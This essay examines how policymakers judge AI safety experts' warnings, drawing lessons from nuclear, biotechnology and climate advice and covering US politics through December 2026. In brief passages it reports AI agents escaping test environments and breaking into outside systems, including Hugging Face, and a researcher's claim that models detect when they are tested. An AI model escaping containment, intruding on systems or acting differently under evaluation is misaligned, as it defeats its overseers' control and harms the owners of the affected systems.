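# The credibility of AI safety experts with policymakers, and lessons from nuclear, biotechnology and climate

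## Who advises governments on AI risk and what credibility means

AI safety experts are researchers, campaigners, funders and company staff who work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 many of them have advised legislators, ministers and regulators, and some warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Few officials can test such a warning themselves, so they have to decide how far to believe the person giving it. Critics give them several reasons for doubt, such as thin evidence, exaggerated danger, undeclared interests and lobbying presented as science. Physicists, biologists and climate scientists faced much the same doubts when they warned governments, and the debate over AI experts draws heavily on those earlier debates.

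### The people who give the advice

The AI safety community has no membership list. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the law professor Frazier (2024) compares it to a lump of play-doh that keeps the shape given by the last person to hold it, and says a shared concern unites its members. But they work for very different kinds of employers and have different things to gain or lose if an official believes them.

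The oldest of the nonprofits is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, founded in 2000. By 2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and the institute now puts much of its effort into public argument and policy. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, makes grants and advocates for its positions in Washington, Brussels and at the United Nations. The Center for AI Safety, founded in San Francisco in 2022, does both research and advocacy. METR and Apollo Research test what AI models can do and how they behave, while the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, a long-established American research organisation, write policy studies. There are also street-level campaign groups. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, collects descriptions of these groups, mostly written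 by the groups themselves, and complains that they get far less money than the rest of the field.

That money comes from a fairly small number of donors. RAND's *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Good Ventures, Longview and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among those who made or recommended gifts. Its funding note also states that donors have no influence over findings. Several of these funders have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning.

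Some advisers work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them for a limited term in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Governments also employ experts directly. Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff have nothing to sell, but they need companies' cooperation to examine models before release and politicians' support for their budgets.

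The last group is the frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. They speak through executives, lobbyists and their own safety researchers. No one knows the models better or has more money at stake in the rules. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports a spike in their lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, as regulation began to look more likely. Leaders of the same company can also push policy in different directions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Its president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) places the network in the "Tech Right", which wants one federal law to override the states' AI laws.

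Officials and journalists often treat all these people as one group. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, traces nonprofit warnings to supporters of one company. A widely used tracker of campaign money sorts political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage thinks these labels hide the factions behind them, and counts six factions in AI politics as a whole. There are signs that people drafting laws also group experts this way. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, describes draft language for licensing outside evaluators of AI models. It would bar evaluators that have recent company employees on staff or take money from company-affiliated funders, which might exclude METR and Apollo. This is one blogger's second-hand account of texts that may since have changed. If it is accurate, the drafters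 see nonprofit testers as a channel for company influence.

A 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found that the AI safety community is close-knit, has its own jargon, relies heavily on reputation and has more influence over policy than its size would suggest. Frazier stresses instead that the community spans a range of countries, disciplines and financial stakes, and is therefore hard to dismiss as a clique. Both descriptions can be accurate, because people with different employers may still have learned their assumptions in the same places. An official who hears the same forecast from a nonprofit, a fellow and a company researcher may therefore not be getting three independent judgments.

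These groups also have different interests. Suppose a government considers strict licensing of large AI models. A big company might profit if the licence kept out smaller rivals, which economists call rent-seeking. A testing organisation would gain work. A campaigner who wants development to stop might gain only the satisfaction of winning, and might well oppose licensing as too weak. An official can ask each of them how their own position would change if their advice became law. Separating the groups on paper is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, lists RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI as civil society reviewers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under industry.

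### Events from 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.
- May 2023: Altman told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, was a precedent for regulating AI.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI experts and by company leaders, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
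- October 2023: President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed to identify the risks of AI that concerned them all.
- May 2024: Governments at a second summit, in Seoul, agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act entered into force.
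- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models.
- January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order.
- January 2025: An international panel of scientists published the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025).
- February 2025: France hosted the next summit in the series under a new name, the AI Action Summit.
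- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which obliges large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks.
- February 2026: The panel published the second edition of its report.
- July 2026: An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
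- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after three years, accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported.
- October 2026: AI safety donors were pouring money into American election races, according to Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*.
- November 2026: The United States held midterm elections on which, by Gage's count, AI-focused political committees had spent $72.3 million, $44.4 million of it from the AI safety and AI populist factions.
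- November 2026: Twenty-six members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus that plans to seek out independent experts, as Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported.
- December 2026: Congress had several AI safety bills before it, among them the FRONTIER Act, and had passed none.

### What credibility is

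Credibility is the extent to which a listener believes a source is competent and honest. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* traces this definition back to Aristotle, who thought a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, virtue and good will. In the 1950s, researchers at Yale reduced the list to expertness and trustworthiness. Trust goes further than credibility, because the person who trusts depends on someone else and can be harmed as a result. A minister may find an adviser credible and still prefer not to base a policy on their advice.

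People can consider an expert competent and still distrust the expert's motives. Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, asked American adults how society regards common jobs. Scientists and researchers were rated highly competent but cold, as were lawyers, accountants and chief executives. A second sample, asked about climate scientists, expressed little distrust overall but suspected them of trying to win research money. Both samples were members of the public answering online, so the results apply only loosely to legislators who meet experts every week. They do suggest that experts are more likely to face doubts about their motives than about their competence, and that more credentials will not do much to ease those doubts.

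Attention is also different from credibility. The pause letter of March 2023 made headlines, but Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that many of the people who wrote and signed it promptly ignored it. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, but that figure doesn't show how many believed them.

Agreement is also different from credibility. A senator can believe all of an expert's testimony and still vote against a bill because it costs too much, or support the bill for local reasons while thinking the expert is a fraud. Whether a bill passes is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone believed its advocates. Agreement and credibility are harder to separate when people judge a speaker. Fiske and Dupree observe that people decide very quickly whether a stranger is on their side, and assume that those who are must be honest. *Should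 We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?* (Andrews, Walter and Atad, 2025) reports two experiments that tried to separate the two, with 474 participants judging expert sources and 411 judging non-experts. Participants learned a source's position either before or after its qualifications. The results qualify the assumption that a credible source will persuade people on topics where values are at stake.

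### Credible, relevant and legitimate

Officials can believe advice and still not use it. David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that advice is more likely to influence action when its users find it credible, relevant (their word is "salient") and legitimate at once. Their article examined how science informs decisions about matters such as water and fisheries.

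The working paper behind the article, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), builds the test up from a simple case in which one scientist advises one decision maker. The advice will be useless unless it is relevant, so the scientist has to know which questions matter to the decision. Credibility becomes an issue when a second scientist gives contrary advice and the decision maker must choose whom to believe. A second decision maker with other concerns adds the need for legitimacy. Both decision makers will want to know who set the questions, who took part and whether anyone considered their side, and they may reject sound, useful advice if the process seems unfair to them.

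Each attribute has a threshold, so a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment answered questions that the parties to the biodiversity treaty were not asking, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, took great care over peer review in its early years, but participants from developing countries began to ask why it had so few scientists from poorer parts of the world.

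Raising one attribute can also lower another. Close contact with officials makes advice more relevant but may make the science look politically influenced. Fellows placed with a committee, for example, know what it needs and when, but their closeness to it gives rivals a reason to discount them. Researchers who stay away from government look more independent, but their advice is less relevant.

Cash and colleagues also write that people who cannot judge a technical claim look instead at the process that produced it, the people who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Officials hearing about AI are usually in this position. Opponents of a finding know that people judge this way, and play up uncertainties and disagreements among the experts.

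The evidence for this comes from case studies of water management, farm research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. Nobody randomly assigned advisers to be relevant or irrelevant, and a scholar who already knows that a report failed can usually find an attribute it lacked. The test is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a law of politics. The audience also decides whether a report passes, so the same report may pass with the US Congress and fail with fishers in Nova Scotia.

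### Four roles for an expert

Credibility also depends on what an expert claims to be doing. In *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke (2012) sorts experts into four roles, which he introduces with the example of a visitor to a town looking for somewhere to eat.

A pure scientist tells the visitor about nutrition but doesn't recommend a restaurant. In AI, this might be a researcher who publishes a paper on how a model stores facts, without trying to inform any particular bill. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers the visitor's factual questions, such as which kitchens stay open after ten. A government institute does this when a ministry asks whether a certain model can find flaws in banking software. An issue advocate tells the visitor to go to the Thai place on the corner, much as a campaigner tells a legislator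 to ban the development of superintelligence. An honest broker gives the visitor a guide to every restaurant in town, with prices. The AI equivalent would be a committee that presented licensing, liability, incident reporting and passing no new law as options, with what is known about the effects of each.

Pielke's later summary, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, also describes a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who recommends the Thai restaurant and claims that nutritional science leaves no alternative. Pielke calls open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but objects to disguising it as science because this leads listeners to suspect everyone who speaks for science. Pielke also doubts that one person can act as arbiter or honest broker on a heated subject, and would leave both roles to committees with recognised authority.

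The roles are ideal types, and Pielke concedes that the pure scientist may not exist. The proper role depends on the situation. People don't want a list of options when a tornado is coming, but an expert who announces the one correct abortion policy has overstepped. Much of the quarrel about AI advisers is over which of these cases AI resembles. People who think catastrophe is close behave as they would before a tornado. Their critics see a dispute over values and money, so they regard the advice as advocacy, even though the advisers were introduced as scientists.

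### Comparisons with nuclear, biotechnology and climate

People on every side of this debate draw on historical examples. Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, both pointed to the IAEA as a model for AI. Advocates of a pause cite the biologists who halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s. These comparisons appeal because in each field researchers themselves warned about a technology that also promised great benefits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case alone.

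Vermeer set four technologies side by side, and chose them largely because influential people were already citing them.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civil and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
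| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "No" for military uses of genetic engineering describes policy in the 1970s and leaves out biological weapons, so the comparison looks neater than it is. Vermeer declines to pick a single match for AI. Nuclear rules offer lessons if AI proves dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, while genetic engineering is the closer comparison if AI proves dangerous and cheap.

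The table doesn't include climate, which comes up when the discussion is more about advice than control. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the IAEA as a model and suggest a body like the IPCC.

The nuclear comparison looks weakest on ownership. A 1946 American law gave a government commission all fissionable material and the related technical information, and most of the physicists who warned about the bomb had no commercial interest in it. Private companies build frontier AI, and some of the best-informed warnings come from people whose employers profit from it. Climate is a closer comparison because private firms sell fossil fuels, though most of the scientists who gave the warnings worked elsewhere. Biologists in the 1970s had a public funder, the US National Institutes of Health, which could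 attach safety rules to its grants.

Nuclear weapons also differ from AI because they need materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect in minute traces. Afina and Lewis argue that AI has no similar material to guard because it is software with uses everywhere. In much of the literature that Hatz reviews, the proposed answer is to govern the advanced chips on which developers train large models, because the chips are tangible and come from few suppliers. This only partly answers the objection, since chips give off no radiation and hardware controls cannot recall a trained model once a developer has released it. These differences matter more for whether a remedy would work than for whether the warning is true, but they also affect credibility. An official who hears a claim about an unreleased AI model often has only the company's word for it, whereas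 a nuclear inspector can check a state's account against a physical trace.

In the Chatham House comment, published in June 2023, Afina and Lewis argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the world what nuclear weapons do, whereas there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. Vermeer likewise found the AI scenarios less detailed and rigorous than the nuclear ones. Since then, AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. These incidents fell far short of catastrophe, but Smalley reports that the founders of the House caucus cited them.

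The historical contrast is also less sharp than it looks. Physicists started warning governments in 1939, six years before the first atomic explosion, and the biologists of the 1970s feared accidents that had not happened. Visible harm did not settle matters quickly either. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb, and points out that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build.

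The comparison is further distorted by what people remember. Biotechnology is usually represented by the February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Vermeer reports that the meeting is widely acknowledged as a success. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the scientists' own restraint as a small part of a longer story. When the federal guidelines came out in June 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing the same evening. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn and questioned researchers from Harvard and MIT, and the city ended up with stricter rules than the federal ones. Failures get less attention. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to withhold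 findings on nuclear fission. Some journals went along, and Soviet physicists took the absence of papers as confirmation that a bomb was possible. Vermeer's study also includes failures, such as American export controls on encryption, which damaged trust in the government for years, and the gene-edited babies born in 2018 despite Chinese regulations and scientists' public warnings.

Hatz argues that historical cases can be useful even when they differ from AI, because they supply concepts, show what is likely to go wrong and make bold proposals easier to discuss. Hatz also repeats historians' caveats that there was only one nuclear age, that its records may be biased and that nobody can rerun it. The commonly cited cases are also mostly ones in which the danger was real or the scientists behaved well. Frazier recalls counterexamples, such as the fear that radio would stop children doing their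 homework. Officials deciding whom to believe can learn a good deal from the famous cases about how experts won or lost policymakers' attention, but not how often such warnings turn out to be right.

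## How officials regard the warnings at the end of 2026

Evidence of what officials think about AI warnings comes from their statements, the laws they enact, and surveys. Statements are plentiful but weak evidence of belief, because a politician who comments on an expert is also talking to voters, donors and party leaders. Laws take more effort, but an accident or public anger can lead a legislator who never believed the experts to support one. A survey can ask about belief directly, if it reaches enough officials and words the question well. In the United States, the autumn of 2026 brought a large number of statements and fewer bills and orders, many of them after one researcher quit his job.

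### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had spent three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he wrote that they were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people at almost everything and improves itself.

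Reporters picked out Coxon's statement that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. He denied that this was marketing and said that senior people soften their language for the press but admit to fear in private.

Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

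These replies are good evidence that Coxon fairly described opinion inside Anthropic, which few outsiders could have known about, but much weaker evidence that the opinion is right, since all three men had worked at the same company. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but they thought it reckless to dismiss people who had seen models that the public had not. Critics explained the warnings more simply, as companies promoting their products and inviting rules that would suit them.

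Coxon, at least, could answer that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He did still own shares in OpenAI. Mills noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly done so after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

The interview with Mills was also more measured than the post. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in checking a model. He called the word doom "kind of silly". As an example of what had changed, he said that models now detect when researchers are testing them, and that people who work with models see this every day. An official could check that claim by asking a company for its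 test records. The extinction forecast, rather than this claim, reached Congress, although officials cannot check the forecast in the same way.

### The reaction in Congress

Within three days of the warnings, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans, and they wanted very different things. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to twenty years, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into every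 AI system. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, reacted more coolly and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

Lieu and Moran had written their bill before Coxon resigned, and many other bills were ready to be taken up when an occasion arose. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. A member who brings out an old bill after a warning has found the warning useful, but has not necessarily changed their mind because of it.

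The Republican leadership, which controlled both chambers, did not act. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess before the midterm elections and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). President Trump had already written in a post that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the same post he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, apparently as a reason for suspicion.

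These leaders gave different reasons, only some of which concern the experts' credibility. Trump thought the warnings were false. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, replied that companies which think the technology is moving too fast can slow themselves down. Johnson repeated this, but he also said he would recall the House "if we had the solution" and warned against writing rules that Congress did not understand. He was objecting to acting, not disputing the warning itself. Senator Rick Scott of Florida was even more pessimistic. In the Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), he pointed out that Congress had failed to pass a budget and asked why anyone expected it to manage AI.

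The most direct comment on credibility came from a Democratic ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. This is one person's opinion, and outsiders can't check how many such visitors the lawmaker has had. But the lawmaker had no voters to please by speaking anonymously, and was contradicting the mood of the party.

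The same lawmaker thought Congress needed a better understanding of AI and supported a select committee, because it would be a waste of the lawmaker's own staff's time to learn about AI when a committee could do the work. So an official can be unpersuaded by a warning and still want the subject investigated, and would probably accept a committee's findings more readily than a researcher's forecast.

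Other politicians found the forecasts persuasive. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Rogers was running in a closely contested state, so he also had electoral reasons to say this. Still, he credited a named person's argument, which few of the other politicians did.

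Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote a letter pressing for a vote on their bill to assess and monitor AI systems. In it they said that recent attacks by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to computer networks. That danger is much narrower than extinction, and by September there were real cases of it. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might escape control, and the incidents made part of that warning easier to believe but did not settle whether the rest was right.

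Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who once worked in technology, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts before a "holy heck moment". Its record on AI supports his claim. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little in response. The advice was not especially alarming and came from the Senate's own members, so alarmism can't explain why Congress ignored it.

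Legislators who were willing to listen also heard conflicting requests. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. The companies had agreed in public that AI was dangerous and needed rules, but they disagreed about the bill under discussion.

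### The complaints of October

By late October, members of both parties were complaining about AI company executives. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) writes that lawmakers heard executives switch between predicting prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance, and found that this made an already angry public harder to deal with.

The members of Congress whom Curi named had different complaints. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, thought the companies were failing to convince people of AI's value and had lost touch with ordinary Americans. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, objected that chief executives such as Altman were asking the world to accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the benefits, and said that billionaires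 could not be trusted to keep people safe. He seemed to want control of the danger taken away from executives. If they talked less about risk, as Curtis and Moreno wanted, they would confirm his suspicion.

A technology may bring both wealth and catastrophe, but the two messages are difficult for a legislator because they call for different policies and come from someone who sells the product. Some of Curi's sources wished that AI executives would behave like the heads of other industries and just build their products safely. If the executives did so, officials would hear less from people who have seen the newest models.

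Anthropic had also confused people with its own draft bill. The bill would have let federal law override state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and it counted an AI incident as catastrophic only if at least fifty people died. The company's head of public affairs then backed away from parts of it. Curi notes that state laws in California and elsewhere also define catastrophe by a number of deaths, so the threshold was less strange than it sounded. The reversal did more harm, because an official who had taken the first version as expert advice now had to wonder what the company wanted. Administration officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had been slow to tell them about incidents involving government websites.

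These complaints all concern companies, and nobody in Curi's account criticises a university researcher or a nonprofit tester. Independent experts might therefore escape the blame if officials can tell them apart from the industry.

### Laws, orders and bills

The states acted first. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and it also gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026 Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

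Legislators in all three states had finished work on their laws before Coxon resigned, so his warning played no part. AI safety groups had campaigned for such laws for years, and the laws contain several things they asked for. Company support also helped, since Anthropic endorsed the California bill before it passed. A legislator unconvinced by the experts could still vote for any of the three, because published plans and incident reports supply evidence that is as useful to someone who suspects the experts of exaggerating as to someone who believes them.

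The Trump administration did more than its language suggested it would. On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump met the heads of the major AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on stronger internal controls and reviews of models. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) describes the next step, a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By December the task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

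AI safety experts have long wanted outside auditing, but that doesn't show that they persuaded Trump. AI agents had by then broken into real systems, and a president could worry about that without believing that humanity is at risk. The companies had also agreed to the accord themselves. Trump told the task force to keep the United States ahead in AI and to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Nonprofit experts could take part as public interest groups, but the list doesn't include independent scientists as a separate group.

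Three serious proposals for a federal law were circulating by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, start a programme of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
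| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule on release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act owes the most to the ideas of the AI safety community. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and followed it with a discussion draft. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research, which Coxon and others fear could lead developers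 to lose control. Somebody on a congressional staff must have listened to that argument, or to a person who makes it, because general anger at technology companies would not have produced such a clause.

It is harder to tell how far the sponsors believe the argument. Most of the act's measures would not start for eighteen months. New agencies need time to hire people and write rules, but that is a slow schedule for anyone who expects a catastrophe within a few years. A discussion draft also commits its sponsors to little, and with only one Republican sponsor, the act is far from having a majority.

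Congress had shifted noticeably on state AI laws. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had proposed a draft that would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Experts had argued against overriding them, but much else changed in those six months. AI agents attacked real systems, public anger grew, and the Democrats won control of the next Congress. Obernolte was also no longer formally a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. With so many causes pushing in the same direction, nobody can say how much of the shift was due to the experts.

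There is less evidence internationally. On 9 November six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A government could have signed because of the summer's incidents alone, or to be polite to the host, so the signatures are little evidence of what the six governments think of the experts.

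### Surveys and the field's own verdict

Press coverage is a poor substitute for a survey of officials. Solender, Basu and Curi quoted members of Congress who had posted online, written a letter or agreed to talk, and legislators with no opinion about AI seldom do any of these. Dozens of the 535 members called for action in September, but the rest may have been doubtful, busy or waiting for their leaders.

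A survey would have its own difficulties, and the anonymous ranking member shows why the wording matters. This lawmaker would presumably answer no if asked whether AI could kill everyone by 2030, and count as a sceptic, but would answer yes if asked whether Congress needs to get a better grip on AI, and count as a supporter. Anyone reading a poll of legislators, congressional staff or British or European parliamentarians should check the exact question, who paid for the poll, how many people refused and whether members answered for themselves or left it to an assistant. Support for "safety testing" in such a poll would be weak evidence of belief in existential risk.

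Well before the events of 2026, members of the AI safety community had their own ideas about why people might not believe them. McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research nonprofit FAR AI, is based on interviews with seventeen people in the field about its prospects and mistakes, held between March 2023 and February 2024.

Nine of the seventeen thought the field had relied too much on abstract argument. Alex Turner, a researcher, complained of long chains of reasoning and loose analogies that nobody had tried to test. Eight found the community too insular, citing its distance from universities and from researchers who study present harms such as discrimination. Two of these eight also disliked its jargon, including "p(doom)" for the probability of catastrophe. Six criticised how it communicated with outsiders, and four of these thought some of the people who spoke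 for it were too extreme or too strange.

David Krueger, another of the interviewees, disagreed about the last point. He thought the field was too timid, and that a phrase such as "AI might take over" gets attention and states the concern clearly. The events of September 2026 partly support both sides. Blunt language got Coxon an enormous audience and a place on the congressional agenda within days, but it also lost him the ranking member's support.

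McLean warns readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. He chose interviewees partly for seniority and partly because he could reach them. Nobody from MIRI took part, although several interviewees criticised it. The interviews covered different topics, so if nine people raised a complaint, the other eight did not necessarily reject it. All of the interviewees took existential risk from AI seriously to some degree. They were also guessing about outsiders, as McLean did not interview officials.

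Some of the criticisms are out of date. Three years before he backed Coxon, Hubinger defended the old theoretical work, saying that there had been no capable models to experiment on and that the best research had since become empirical. By 2026 senators could cite attacks by real AI agents. Three interviewees also regretted that the field had long treated public campaigning and legislation as futile, which it rarely does now. The complaint about companies still applies. Five interviewees thought it was probably bad that worries about safety had helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and Daniel Filan asked what people would think if climate campaigners had started the three biggest oil companies.

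## Giving evidence that the danger is real

On 14 December 2023 six members of the US House wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to complain about research on AI safety. President Biden's executive order had just given NIST an AI Safety Institute, and the agency planned to pay outside groups for some of the institute's research. The six were the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee and on two of its subcommittees, so the letter was hard to dismiss as partisan.

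### The House Science Committee's letter

A planned grant prompted the letter. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that NIST staff told committee staff in November that the agency planned to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. Two unnamed sources identified one as RAND. The letter named neither group and criticised the field as a whole.

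*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) quotes committee members describing findings in the field as "often self-referential", meaning that researchers support their claims by citing one another. Ten papers can then look like ten confirmations when nine of them repeat one observation. An official can test for this by tracing a claim's footnotes back to the first experiment and counting how many separate teams have run it.

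The members also complained that the work had not been improved by expert criticism. In peer review, independent specialists read a study before publication and can demand changes or reject it. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological attacks as research that had not gone through academic peer review. They also cited the Statement on AI Risk, the one-sentence declaration about extinction published in May 2023. The committee was right not to accept the statement as a research finding, because it has no data or method for a reviewer to examine. It is still evidence of what its signatories believed, which may interest an official.

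Critics also charged that the field's tests do not measure what their designers claim. A chatbot can answer exam questions about viruses by repeating what is in textbooks, and may still be no help to someone in a laboratory. The members thought that good tests for language models could take years to develop, even without accounting for how different industries use the models. Researchers also disagreed about definitions. Two teams can report very different rates of "deception" because one counts every false statement and the other counts only those that serve a goal.

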